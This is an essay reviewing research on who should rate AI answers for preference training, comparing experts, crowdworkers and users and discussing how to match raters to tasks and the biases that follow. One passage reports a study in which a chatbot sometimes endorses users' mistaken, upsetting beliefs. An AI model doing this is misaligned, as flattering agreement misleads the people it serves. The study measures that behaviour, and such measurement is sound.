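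Experts sometimes add little. In *Physician vs. AI-generated messages in urology*, five volunteers without medical training ranked answers from four urologists and two chatbots to 20 questions about an enlarged prostate. They preferred the chatbots' answers, with an average rank of 2.6 against 3.9 for the urologists', and found them more empathetic. Two specialists rated the chatbots' answers more complete and about as accurate, scoring them 4.5 for accuracy against 4.6 for the urologists', a difference that wasn't significant. Since accuracy was similar, the volunteers did no obvious harm by choosing the warmer answers.

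Laypeople's ratings of warmth can be biased by who they think wrote an answer. Online participants in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* also rated chatbots' answers to patients as more empathetic than physicians' answers. But they gave an answer a higher empathy score if they believed a physician had written it, whether or not one had. A developer who wants lay judgements of tone should hide from raters who wrote each answer.

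Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, tested something very close to the warfarin question. Three doctors, with one, four and 23 years of experience, compared two answers to each of 70 real queries that hospital staff had sent to a drug information centre in Hannover. One answer was from the centre's staff and the other from ChatGPT 3.5. More than half of the queries involved drugs that change each other's effects, as ibuprofen and warfarin do.

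All three raters preferred the centre's answers, and they agreed almost perfectly about which answer was better (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.943, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The first-year doctor's labels were nearly the same as the senior pharmacologist's, so using the pharmacologist added little. This fits the idea that expertise matters less when one answer is much better than the other.

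Surprisingly for experts, the doctors agreed much less about whether an answer contained a factual error (0.486) than about its overall quality. They may have noticed different mistakes in the same bad answers. The study had no lay raters, and the three doctors also co-wrote the paper. ChatGPT 3.5 is far weaker than current models, so with today's answers the gap would probably be narrower and experience might matter more.

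### What laypeople miss

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed comparison of experts and laypeople in *What Users Cannot See*. They collected Reddit posts in which people vented or sought advice, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reply. They wanted to know which of three things the replies did.

Suppose someone writes that her sister ruined her birthday on purpose. A reply can comfort her, suggest another explanation for what her sister did, or agree that it was deliberate. Chi and colleagues call these soothing, reframing, and endorsing. Endorsing may be appropriate, but it can also entrench a mistaken and upsetting belief.

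Two clinically trained raters from a university counselling programme judged 60 replies. About three laypeople, drawn from a group of 94 American adults on the online platform Prolific, also judged each reply. Everyone used essentially the same checklist. In the table, the agreement scores run from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), and the last two columns compare the laypeople's majority verdict with the experts' verdict in cases where both experts agreed.

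| | Agreement between the two experts | Agreement between laypeople | Agreement between lay and expert averages | Laypeople noticed it when present | Laypeople reported it when absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 86% | 41% |
| Reframing | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 67% | 20% |
| Endorsing | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.41 | 60% | 14% |

Chi and colleagues emphasise that laypeople missed 40% of the endorsement that both experts noticed. There were only 30 such cases, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 25% to 58%. Laypeople also seem to have been more cautious about reporting endorsement, rather than worse at recognising it. Subtracting the last column from the one before it gives 45 points for soothing, 47 for reframing and 46 for endorsing, so by this measure they could tell presence from absence about equally well for all three.

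The experts also had trouble with endorsement. They agreed with each other (0.40) about as well as the lay average agreed with the expert average (0.41). This suggests that a few laypeople who answer a precise question can recover part of what an expert would notice. The comparison doesn't show that one layperson is as good as one expert, because averages contain less noise than individual ratings, and any two laypeople hardly agreed about endorsement.

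An ordinary preference label would contain much less of this information. Chi and colleagues told the model to reply sometimes as a friend and sometimes as a therapist. It endorsed more as a friend and reframed more as a therapist, but laypeople rated the two kinds of reply almost equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4. The experts didn't rate helpfulness, so it's unclear whether they would have preferred the therapist replies.

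Two AI judges matched the experts' average better than the laypeople's average did, with scores between 0.63 and 0.72. This seems to conflict with Jha's finding that AI judges agree more with the crowd, possibly because Chi and colleagues gave their judges detailed definitions of what to look for, while Jha asked for an overall preference. If so, whether an AI judge resembles an expert may depend partly on what it is asked to judge.

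### Experts who disagree with each other

People also agree more when they have precise instructions. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), two lawyers checked AI-generated legal reasoning against lists of the issues it should cover, and their agreement had an alpha of 0.87. They were stricter than the AI judges, which sometimes accepted a legal concept that only resembled the right one. Laypeople might well make the same mistake, but the study didn't include any.

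Without such a checklist, agreement can be very low. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) had 16 experts score AI answers about management decisions, and the average correlation between two experts was only 0.158, partly because they gave nearly everything high scores, which left few differences to rank. By the standard formula for averaging raters, the average scores from two such panels of 16 would correlate at about 0.75, so a large panel's average is fairly stable even though a single expert's score is mostly noise.

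Experts who evaluated a maternal health assistant for *MATRI* (2026) agreed poorly about how well it communicated. The researchers attribute this to the subjectivity of judging tone, clarity and whether an answer is too alarming. Hiring a midwife instead of a crowdworker probably doesn't make ratings of communication much more reliable, though it may help considerably with ratings of medical content.

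Experts can agree with each other less than crowdworkers do. In *Towards Filling the Gap in Conversational Search* (2023), people marked the relevant snippets in search results, and on one measure the three experts agreed with each other less than Mechanical Turk "masters" or Prolific workers did. The researchers still used the experts' choices as the reference for judging everyone else. With three experts and two topics, this is weak evidence about experts in general, but it illustrates why agreement within a pool is a bad way to choose between pools.

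Raters sometimes disagree with expert labels because the item itself is ambiguous. *Exposing ambiguities in a relation-extraction gold standard with crowdsourcing* (2015) tested crowdworkers on 60 descriptions of how a drug relates to a disease. Of the 168 people who took the entry quiz, 32 passed. The crowd's most popular choice matched the published expert label 72% of the time. The crowd was nearly unanimous on the 20 items where three experts had all agreed, with an average agreement of 92%, but this fell to 50% on the 40 items where one expert had dissented.

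Some of the crowd's apparent errors may therefore be on items without a clear right answer. A developer could also use disagreement among crowdworkers as a cheap way to flag comparisons that need closer attention. This wouldn't flag the warfarin question, though, if the crowdworkers all chose the same wrong answer.

In other cases, an expert and a layperson disagree because their instructions don't say what threshold to apply. For *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), one expert and one non-expert judged the outcomes of 90 astronomy research questions. Their agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.17. The researchers suspect this was partly because the instructions didn't specify how sceptical to be before accepting that work had "substantially resolved" a question. Better instructions might have helped more than using a second expert.

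These studies suggest that experts are most useful when an answer depends on a specific claim or concept that laypeople can't check, such as a drug interaction or a legal term, and the rater has to judge that claim directly. They are less obviously useful for judging tone and general helpfulness. The evidence for experts' advantage on specialist claims is thin, because few of the studies asked laypeople and experts the same question about the same facts. None of them covers programming, where running the code can often be a better test than anyone's opinion.

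### When laypeople are the better judges

For some questions, experts' answers are the wrong ones to collect. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) draws on a study in which laypeople and legal professionals from elite law schools answered the same questions about contracts. Laypeople considered hidden fees unfair and thought the customer had only partly consented to them, but expected a court to enforce the contract anyway. Most of the language models the researchers tested gave answers closer to the laypeople's than to the lawyers'.

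Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether she has to pay a hidden fee. A lawyer should judge whether the answer describes the law correctly. But if a company asks whether its customers will feel cheated by the fee, laypeople should judge the answer, and a lawyer's training may even get in the way. In Coyne's terms, the two groups supply evidence about different things. The same model could therefore be too close to lay opinion on the legal question but about right on the question about customers.

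Experts may also favor their own field's way of doing things, and this bias could be mistaken for superior knowledge if their labels are used as the standard.

### What would a reward model learn?

Nobody seems to have trained one reward model on MultiPref's expert labels and another on its crowd labels. Jha conjectures that the choice of rater pool would affect training, but didn't test it.

Kaufmann and colleagues trained on the two pools together. For each comparison, they randomly picked one of the four labels, to imitate the usual practice of paying for only one. They then gave the reward model the level of agreement among all four raters, as a sign of how much better the winning answer was. This raised its score on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, by 3 percentage points over standard training. It also matched the standard reward model's final score with about 30% fewer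 comparisons. So some of the value of MultiPref's four labels comes from the disagreement between them, which a developer would lose by replacing them with a single expert's label.

*RE-PO* (2025) instead estimated how reliable each of MultiPref's 227 raters was and gave less weight to those who seemed unreliable. Most raters seemed reliable, but the labels of a minority counted for much less. Language models trained this way did better on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chatbots, than models trained with ordinary DPO.

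The number of experts in that tail is worth checking. The method estimates rater reliability and the correct labels together, much as Dawid and Skene did, so it could wrongly classify a lone pharmacist as a careless rater. AlpacaEval 2 also relies on an AI judge. If AI judges favour the crowd's preferences, as they did in Jha's experiment, some of the improvement could come from matching those preferences better.

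A direct test would train one reward model on the experts' 20,922 labels and another on the crowdworkers' 20,922, then test both on new comparisons that both pools had judged. If each model were better at predicting its own pool's labels, the pools would differ in what they look for. If the expert-trained model were better at predicting both pools' labels, the experts' labels would probably just be less noisy. With 2,000 test comparisons and an accuracy of about 70%, each score would have a standard error of about 1 percentage point, so a difference of that size would be easy to miss.

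Neither result would establish that the experts were right about the facts. To test that, the researchers would need comparisons in which the better answer is already known. For example, a pharmacist could take good answers about medicines, add a dangerous mistake to a copy of each, and make the copy a little longer and kinder. The reward model trained on better labels should prefer the original more often.

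## Does assigning by knowledge or interest beat assigning at random?

Matching keeps the same raters and changes which tasks each one judges. Comparing experts with crowdworkers doesn't test this, because it changes who is in the pool. Suppose a pool has ten pharmacists and ten lawyers, and half the questions are medical and half legal. Each rater is right 90% of the time in their own field and 70% of the time in the other. Assigning questions at random would get 80% of the labels right, and matching them by field would raise that to 90%.

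Now suppose crowdworkers would be right 65% of the time on both subjects. Comparing them with randomly assigned experts would show a difference of 15 percentage points, none of which comes from matching. If the experts worked only in their own fields, the difference would be 25 points, but the results wouldn't show how much of it came from matching.

A fair test compares assignment by knowledge or interest with random assignment, using the same people or two groups formed at random, and keeps the amount of work equal. The closest studies come from crowdsourcing and mostly use tasks with a known right answer.

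### Routing tasks by subject

*iCrowd* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2015) tested a system that estimates each worker's skill by subject. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 53 workers answered 360 questions comparing two foods by calories, two basketball teams by championships won, two cars by fuel use, or two countries by size. In a separate task, 25 workers judged whether 110 answers from the website Yahoo Answers properly addressed the question. The answers covered six subjects, including hunting, philosophy and the 2006 football World Cup.

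The same person's skill could vary widely by topic. One worker answered 95% of the questions about countries correctly but only 52% of those about basketball, about as good as guessing. iCrowd is designed to use this variation as follows.

1. Give each new worker some test questions with known answers, and reject those who score too low on average.
2. Estimate her accuracy on every other task from her results on similar tasks. If she was right about one iPhone, for example, she is probably good at questions about other iPhones.
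3. Send each task to the three available workers with the highest estimates for it.
4. Take the majority answer, treat it as probably right, and update the estimates.

Fan and colleagues compared iCrowd with random assignment, where they combined the answers by either majority vote or an iterative method like Dawid and Skene's. They also compared it with assigning tasks to the workers with the best average accuracy over all subjects. iCrowd was about 10% more accurate overall than these alternatives, and over 20% more accurate on some subjects. It gained little on cars, where even the best worker was right only 76% of the time, compared with more than 90% for the best workers in the other three subjects of that dataset.

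The comparison with assigning by average accuracy matters most, because that rule already takes advantage of workers who are good at everything. iCrowd's lead over it suggests that subject-specific skill is worth tracking. The gain on the larger set is more convincing than the gain on the smaller one, which had only 110 questions, giving each accuracy figure a standard error of 4 or 5 percentage points. The average subject in the smaller set had only 18 questions, so a 20-point gain on one subject would come from about four questions.

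Assigning each worker the task she was best at did only slightly better than relying on the initial test alone, because other workers may be better at that task. iCrowd did better by also checking whether she was among the best workers for the task.

Fan and colleagues collected up to ten answers to each task, then replayed every assignment rule on those answers, using three per task, rather than running each rule live. MultiPref would allow the same kind of test on a smaller scale. Replaying compares the rules fairly because they all draw on the same people, but it can't show whether someone who gets only questions about cars becomes faster, more careful or bored. Because iCrowd rejects workers who fail the initial test, some of its lead over random assignment may come from screening.

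### Routing tasks by general reliability

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2015) ran their rules live in *QASCA*. Whenever a Mechanical Turk worker asked for work, six systems each chose four questions, and the worker received all 24 in random order. Every system therefore had the same workers at the same time. Each system collected an average of three answers per question.

QASCA keeps a running estimate of the right answer to each question and of the kinds of mistakes each worker makes. It assigns each worker the four questions on which that worker's answers are expected to improve the results most. The table compares QASCA with random assignment and with MaxMargin, a rule for selecting the most useful questions regardless of who will answer them. The scores for films and general tweets are accuracies. The other three are F-scores, which combine the share of target items that workers found with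 the share of their finds that were correct.

| Task | Questions | Workers | Random | MaxMargin | QASCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two films came out first | 1,000 | 97 | 86.4% | 88.0% | 98.3% |
| Whether a tweet about a company is positive, neutral or negative | 1,000 | 101 | 72.2% | 73.3% | 84.6% |
| Whether two descriptions refer to the same product | 2,000 | 193 | 71.1% | 72.0% | 86.0% |
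| Finding positive tweets about Apple | 1,000 | 104 | 80.9% | 83.9% | 95.7% |
| Finding negative tweets about Apple | 1,000 | 101 | 74.7% | 76.0% | 86.7% |

QASCA beat random assignment by 12 to 15 points, a gap far too large to be chance with this many questions. MaxMargin, which doesn't consider who the worker is, beat random assignment by only 1 to 3 points, so most of QASCA's gain seems to come from knowing something about the worker. The six systems performed about equally at first, and QASCA pulled ahead as it learned more about the workers and the questions.

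But QASCA doesn't measure which subjects each worker is good at. It might estimate how often a worker fails to recognise two descriptions of the same product, but not whether she knows more about cameras than about phones. On the film questions, Zheng and colleagues recovered the right answers equally often when they replaced each worker's full pattern of mistakes with a single accuracy figure. The 12-point gain on films therefore probably came from using reliable workers where another answer would make the most difference. This would be useful for preference labels too, but it isn't matching by expertise.

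*Achieving budget-optimality with adaptive schemes in crowdsourcing* (2016) reports that earlier analyses suggested minimal gains from assigning tasks based on the answers collected so far, and re-examines the question with a more general model. The earlier analyses probably suggested so little gain because simple models treat all tasks as equally hard, so moving effort from easy tasks to difficult ones has no benefit.

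Zheng, who was lead author on *QASCA*, later added subjects to his model of workers. In his thesis (Zheng, 2017), he gives the example of a worker who may be better at questions about photos of the basketball player Stephen Curry than about photos of the actor Leonardo DiCaprio.

### Matching by Facebook likes

*Pick-A-Crowd* (Difallah, Demartini and Cudré-Mauroux, 2013) matched people to tasks by interest. The researchers recruited more than 170 workers through Mechanical Turk to use a Facebook app, which could see the pages each worker had liked. The tasks were 300 pictures, such as photos of actors or scenes from films, with five possible answers each, and 20 open-ended questions about cricket. Workers could skip questions they couldn't answer.

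In one method, the person posting the task chose relevant Facebook categories, and the system picked the workers who liked the most pages in those categories. In another, the system searched the text of liked pages for words in the task description and counted each matching page as a vote for the workers who liked it. The table compares the majority answers of five workers chosen in these ways with those of the first five people to take the task on Mechanical Turk.

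| Subject | First five workers | Matched by category | Matched by page text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football players | 80% | 98% | 92% |
| Actors | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Bands | 70% | 96% | 96% |
| Book authors | 50% | 94% | 96% |
| Film scenes | 64% | 74% | 60% |
| Anime characters | 86% | 70% | 84% |
| Cricket | 0% | 54% | 72% |
| Average | 62% | 83% | 85% |

Difallah and colleagues emphasise a 29% improvement, from 66% for the first three Mechanical Turk workers to 85% for the best matching method. Part of the gain comes from cricket, which has only 20 questions but counts for a seventh of the average. Without cricket, matching by page text beats the first five workers by 15 points instead of 23. On film scenes and anime, matching by page text did slightly worse than no matching.

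The 85% is the best of ten results, from five matching methods each tested with three and with five workers. Two of the ten averaged 66%, no better than the first three Mechanical Turk workers. One of those two came from using three workers and a method that searched a database for direct links between the possible answers and the pages a worker liked, such as a link between Lionel Messi and FC Barcelona. The improvement from matching by interest can therefore range from large to none, depending on how the system measures interest.

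The bigger problem with the baseline is that the first workers to take a task aren't a random sample, and they worked on a different platform from the matched workers. People who agree to install a Facebook app may be more engaged than people who take the next paid task. The app also let workers compete with their friends, which may have made them try harder. A better baseline would be five randomly chosen users of the app.

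The cricket questions show why choosing among the app's users could still matter. Of the 35 workers who tried them, 13 got none right, while the best got most right. Unless a system can tell these workers apart, a vote may include several who know nothing about cricket.

### Does liking a subject mean knowing it?

Difallah and colleagues found no clear relationship between how many relevant pages a worker had liked and how accurate she was. Workers with more than about 30 relevant likes tended to be accurate, but those with few ranged from very good to useless, which makes sense because someone can follow cricket for decades without ever liking a cricket page.

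A developer with a large pool could therefore choose raters with a long record of interest in a subject, and draw no conclusion from the lack of a record. In a small pool, choosing this way would leave out many knowledgeable raters. It is also of little use for medicine. A cricket fan learns players' names by watching cricket, but a person who likes pages about healthy living may learn as many false claims about drugs as true ones.

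Letting people choose their own tasks does not ensure that they know the subject. Mechanical Turk workers normally pick tasks from a list, so those who answered the cricket questions had chosen them. Yet one commented that they had no idea how to answer most of the questions.

Choosing workers by general reputation didn't solve the problem either. Difallah and colleagues paid four times as much for Mechanical Turk "masters", who have a good record on earlier tasks, but the masters averaged only 54%. They did much better than ordinary workers on cricket, at 72%, but scored 10% on football players and anime, less than the 20% expected from guessing. They may have skipped many of those questions rather than guess, but that would still have left the task undone.

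Interest might have benefits that accuracy doesn't measure, such as making people work faster, do more tasks or quit less often. These trials provide little evidence on this. Workers clicked on 57% of the notifications Pick-A-Crowd sent when it had a task for them, so the system had to wait or find someone else for many tasks. Difallah and colleagues acknowledge that matching may take longer than letting anyone take the next task, but consider the delay acceptable when good answers matter more than quick ones. They didn't compare how long people stayed or how much they did with and without matching, and neither did Fan and colleagues or Zheng and colleagues.

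If workers decline many tasks, accuracy also becomes harder to measure. A matched pharmacist who answers only the questions she finds easy will look very accurate, but the hard questions will go to someone else. A fair trial should count every task the rule assigned, including those left unanswered.

### Learning from partly random assignment

Testing many assignment rules separately would be expensive, but peer review offers a cheaper approach. To make collusion between reviewers harder, conference organisers began assigning papers partly at random, limiting the chance that any reviewer would get a particular paper. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) shows that this randomness can be used to estimate how other rules would have performed.

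Suppose a system sends each medical question to a pharmacist or a nurse with equal probability. The pharmacists turn out to be right 90% of the time and the nurses 70%, so the overall accuracy is 80%. The developer wants to know what would have happened if pharmacists had received 90% of the questions. Each recorded result gets the weight

(chance of this assignment under the new rule) / (chance under the old rule)

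which is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for the pharmacists' labels and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for the nurses'. The estimated accuracy is then 0.5 × 1.8 × 90% + 0.5 × 0.2 × 70% = 88%. The developer never had to use the new rule. In this simple case you could get the answer by averaging the two groups directly, but the same weights work when thousands of people each have a different chance of getting each task.

The method fails if the new rule makes assignments that the old one could not have made. If generalists had no chance of getting a medical question, the recorded labels contain no information about how well they would have done on one. Saveski and colleagues deal with such gaps in three ways.

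- They can assume the best and worst possible scores for the missing cases. If the new rule gave a fifth of medical questions to generalists, the estimated accuracy would then span a range of 20 points.
- They can assume that a reviewer who is a better match on every available measure will do at least as well. This held for 80% of the pairs they could check at one venue and 76% at the other, so it's a reasonable rule of thumb but often wrong.
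- They can assume that two assignments with similar measures will have similar results. Most of the missing cases closely resembled some observed one.

Saveski and colleagues applied the method to a workshop on privacy, with 95 papers and 35 reviewers, and to one stage of the 2022 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, with 8,450 papers and 3,145 reviewers. Both venues had capped the chance of assigning any given reviewer to any given paper at about 50%. The main outcome was reviewers' own ratings of how well they knew the paper's subject, and the patterns were similar for how confident reviewers felt.

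The workshop gave equal weight to reviewers' bids and to the text similarity between each submission and the reviewer's past papers. Putting 75% to 90% of the weight on text similarity would have given reviewers papers they knew more about, even under the worst-case assumption about missing results. Above 90%, the assignments would have differed so much from the real ones that the estimates became imprecise. Bids therefore seem to have been a poorer guide to expertise than past papers, at least at this small workshop.

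At AAAI, relying mainly on the subject areas that authors and reviewers chose, rather than on text similarity, would have made assignments worse. The effect of relying even more on text was unclear. Giving more weight to positive bids might have raised reviewers' expertise slightly. This is consistent with the workshop result because AAAI used bids to adjust a score that already included text similarity, while at the workshop, giving bids more weight meant giving text less. Interest may be more useful for choosing between qualified people than for finding them.

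Like the earlier tests of reviewer matching, this one relies on self-reports. A reviewer who knows the subject may still write a lazy or hostile review. Saveski and colleagues point out that reviewers may be more willing to return if they get the papers they bid for. A conference could reasonably accept slightly less expertise to keep its reviewers.

Saveski and colleagues found that randomisation reduced expertise very little at either venue. Under a 50% cap, a paper may go to its second- or third-best reviewer instead of the best, but that reviewer still has a good score. This suggests that the best few matches differ little, so a developer could add some randomness to a matching system without losing much. The result doesn't show that random assignment works nearly as well as matching, or what would happen if a cryptography paper went to a randomly chosen AI researcher.

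### People who judge answers to their own prompts

Another way to match by interest is to let people judge answers to their own questions. Anthropic's early crowdworkers did this, and ChatGPT sometimes shows users two answers and asks which they prefer. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) calls users the best experts on answers to their own prompts, but warns that many may click carelessly because nothing depends on their choice.

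They propose showing each user answers from two different models, one of which is usually better. If the stronger model gives the better answer with probability p, their formula for the chance that a user picks it is

0.5 + η·(p − 0.5)

where η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for someone who clicks at random to 1 for someone who always judges carefully. Over many choices, attentive users should favour the stronger model more often, and the developer can drop the labels of users who don't.

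Cai and Li tested this with simulated users. Most of their experiments used 400 users with 50 labels each, and a reward model chose the better answer whenever a user was "attentive". Models trained only on labels from the 80% of users who seemed most attentive beat the original model 1 to 6 percentage points more often than models trained on everyone's labels. When both answers came from the same model, this filter couldn't identify careless users and made no difference.

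Careless users were easy to find in the simulation because, in its main version, the stronger model gave the better answer 98% of the time. A simulated user with an η of 0.98 would pick the stronger model's answer 48 or 49 times out of 50, and one with an η of 0.2 only about 30 times. Real users choosing between two good models would be much harder to tell apart.

More importantly, the experiment doesn't test whether people judge answers to their own prompts better than other people would. In its formula, an attentive user prefers the stronger model's answer as often as the whole population would, regardless of who wrote the prompt. Cai and Li argue that users have better domain knowledge, which is plausible for a programmer asking about her own code but much less so for a patient asking whether ibuprofen is safe.

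The filter could also remove the wrong people. It assumes that the stronger model wins equally often on every user's prompts, so someone who asks only simple questions, which both models answer well, may look careless. Someone who consistently prefers the weaker model's shorter answers may look careless too. But the patient who reads both answers carefully and picks the dangerous one may pass the filter if he favours the stronger model on everything else.

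A developer could easily test the claim directly by asking users to judge answers to their own prompts and to other users' prompts, then having pharmacists or programmers check the facts in the answers. Users should also say which answer better met their needs.

### From quiz questions to preferences

None of these trials measured how matching affects preference labels for a language model, and the reported gains from choosing raters for that task come largely from simulations. The crowdsourcing results make it quite likely that matching can improve answers to factual questions if people differ a lot in what they know. Matching is much less certain to improve preference labels by a useful amount.

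A trial on a general mix of prompts could easily miss a benefit of matching that matters a great deal for questions about medicines, because comparisons depend on much more than subject knowledge. Suppose one comparison in five needs subject knowledge, and matching raises accuracy on those by 15 points. If it changes nothing else, overall accuracy will rise by only 3 points. Detecting a rise from 80% to 83% would take about 2,600 comparisons with known answers under each rule, matched and random assignment. If the developer tested only comparisons that need subject knowledge, it could detect a rise from 75% to 90% with about 100 under each rule.

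Another reason is that someone has to decide what counts as a right answer. This was easy for the film and country questions. The Yahoo questions were closer to preference data, because workers had to judge the quality of a written answer. Fan and colleagues counted an answer as good if the asker had chosen it as the best and it had many more positive than negative votes. This measures popularity as much as correctness. By this standard, randomly assigned workers judged only about 40% of the World Cup answers correctly, which is worse than guessing.

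Those workers may have known little about football, or they may have judged the answers by different standards from the Yahoo users who voted. A dietitian who rejected a popular but false answer about weight loss would also have counted as wrong. iCrowd raised the scores partly by finding workers who agreed with Yahoo's users. A developer who measured a matching system the same way could mistake agreement with a particular audience for expertise.

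Sometimes a developer wants raters to agree with a particular person. In *Personalized Human Computation*, Organisciak, Dumais and colleagues (2013) studied how crowdworkers could predict someone else's tastes. In their "taste-matching" approach, the person rates a few examples, and the system uses ratings from workers with similar tastes. For example, if someone likes plain salt shakers, a worker who likes the same ones can help predict which others that person would enjoy. In another approach, workers look at the person's ratings and guess what that person would think of something new.

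Matching raters to users by taste could help personalise a chatbot. A user who prefers short, direct answers could get a model trained on labels from raters who like them too. It's less clear whose tastes the raters should match when thousands of people with different tastes use the same model.

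## What biases can choosing raters introduce?

When thousands of people use a model, the raters' tastes should resemble those of its users. Matching raters by interest can work against this, because people who love a subject often want different answers than people with a passing question about it.

### When enthusiasts stand in for everyone

Imagine that a user asks a chatbot how to make better coffee at home. Answer A gives four short tips. Answer B is three times as long and covers grind size, water temperature and brewing ratios. Suppose 20% of people are coffee enthusiasts, and 80% of them prefer the longer answer, compared with 40% of everyone else. The share of the whole population that prefers it is

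0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 40% = 48%

so a narrow majority would choose the short answer. If a developer sends coffee questions only to enthusiasts, 80% of the labels will favour the long answer, and the majority verdict flips.

The enthusiasts chose differently because they want different things from other people, not because they made a mistake, so testing their knowledge of coffee wouldn't reveal the problem. The effect on a reward model could be large. Under the usual formula for fallible choice with a β of 1, if 48% of raters prefer the long answer, the short answer is better by 0.08, practically a tie, but if 80% prefer the long answer, it is better by 1.39.

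Collecting more labels from enthusiasts doesn't help, because the estimate converges on 80%, which is 32 percentage points too high. Three people chosen at random would give an estimate with a typical error of 29 points, which is very large but still smaller than the error from a million enthusiasts.

The whole population may also be the wrong target, since enthusiasts probably ask more questions about coffee. If they ask more than a quarter of those questions, most people who read the answer will prefer the long one. A developer therefore needs to know who asks about a subject before deciding whether its raters are unrepresentative.

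These percentages are invented, and the real gap between enthusiasts and everyone else could be much smaller. The two groups could plausibly differ over length, since Zhang and colleagues found that verbosity was the most common cause of disagreement between raters. But that doesn't show that enthusiasts prefer long answers.

### Is it the subject or the rater?

Matching can also make it impossible to tell differences between subjects from differences between raters, a problem statisticians call confounding. Suppose pharmacists judge all the medical comparisons and choose the shorter answer 70% of the time, while lawyers judge all the legal ones and choose the shorter answer 30% of the time. Perhaps medical answers should be shorter than legal ones, or perhaps pharmacists like short answers more than lawyers do, whatever the subject. Both explanations predict the same labels, so the developer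 can't tell which is right by collecting more labels in the same way.

One difference between raters is harmless here. If a lenient rater adds the same bonus c to every answer, the bonus cancels in a comparison:

(reward of A + c) − (reward of B + c) = reward of A − reward of B

Liu, Shi and Sun point out that developers can estimate only differences in reward from comparisons. Leniency would matter if one rater scored answer A and another scored answer B, because the answer scored by the more lenient rater would have an unfair advantage.

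Differences in raters' criteria don't cancel out. Suppose the curt warning about ibuprofen gets 3 points for accuracy and 1 for warmth, and the kind but wrong answer gets 1 for accuracy and 4 for warmth. A rater who counts accuracy fully and warmth at half value scores them 3.5 and 3, and picks the warning. A rater who does the reverse scores them 2.5 and 4.5 and picks the wrong answer, and no bonus can make these two raters agree.

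Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat confounding as a causal problem. In their example, medical experts ask niche questions, get answers full of jargon, and like them partly because of their profession. A reward model can't learn from these labels whether jargon suits the question or the person. The same problem can arise whenever people judge answers to their own prompts, as Anthropic's early crowdworkers did.

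Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how much this matters using Anthropic's data, which has two parts. In one, people sought help, and the labels reflect how helpful the answers were. In the other, people tried to provoke harmful answers, and the labels reflect harmlessness. Each criterion was therefore applied to only one kind of prompt. They also used other researchers' synthetic labels, which apply each criterion to the other kind of prompt, to vary the mix of usual and swapped combinations.

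They trained three kinds of reward model on 30,000 comparisons per mixture, giving each model the criterion that applied. The simplest was a single network, and the second had a separate output for each criterion. The third also had a component that predicted the criterion from the model's internal summary of the text. Training adjusted the summary to make this prediction harder, in order to stop the model from relying on the kind of prompt. The table shows accuracy on new comparisons, where guessing would score 50%.

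| Swapped combinations in training | Single network, swapped test | Separate outputs, swapped test | Separate outputs and guessing component, swapped test | Separate outputs and guessing component, usual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 68.4% |
| 10% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 68.4% |
| 20% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 67.9% |
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 66.3% |

When training included no swapped combinations, all three models did little better than guessing on them, and the more elaborate designs didn't help. With 10% swapped, the most elaborate model gained 5.4 points, over half of its gain with 50%, and did no worse on the usual combinations. The single network gained only 1 point. Even a small overlap seems to help a lot, but only if the reward model can use it.

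Real raters might produce a smaller effect than this, because helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict directly, while pharmacists and lawyers presumably agree about most of what makes an answer good. But developers usually don't know which criterion a rater applied. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking raters for their reasons, or inferring their aims from background information and past behaviour.

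### Experts judging work close to their own

Experts may know more about work in their own field but be less impartial about it. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found both effects in the committees of scientists that score research grant applications at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

An earlier draft, Li's *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), describes the method in detail. Li collected almost 100,000 applications and counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Closeness alone would be misleading, because good scientists get more citations. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent committee members. Permanent members are about as qualified as temporary ones but have more influence.

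In the draft, each additional close permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as raising the application's quality by a quarter of a standard deviation. But committees were also better at telling strong applications from weak ones when influential members worked in the same area. Treating close applicants like everyone else would have removed both the favouritism and the benefit of members' knowledge, and lowered the quality of funded research by 2% to 3%. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) reports from the published version that excluding closely linked reviewers would lower average quality by around 3%.

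Li measured quality mainly by later citations, including citations to papers that rejected applicants published anyway. This measure is reasonable but not neutral, because a scientist's close colleagues are among the people most likely to cite her. In the published abstract, Li cautiously concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias.

The study also suggests a way to tell knowledge from favouritism. Knowledge helps strong applications and hurts weak ones, while favouritism helps both. A developer could look for the same pattern in comparisons where the better answer is known. In the sore knee example, one answer might recommend exercises and the other a painkiller. A physiotherapist might pick the exercises 95% of the time when they're the better answer and 40% of the time when they're worse, compared with 65% and 35% for a generalist.

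The physiotherapist knows more than the generalist but is biased towards exercise. If exercise is the better answer half the time, she is right 77.5% of the time and the generalist 65%. But if exercise is the better answer in only one case in ten, her accuracy falls to 63.5%, slightly below the generalist's. Whether a biased expert is more accurate than a generalist therefore depends on which questions she is given.

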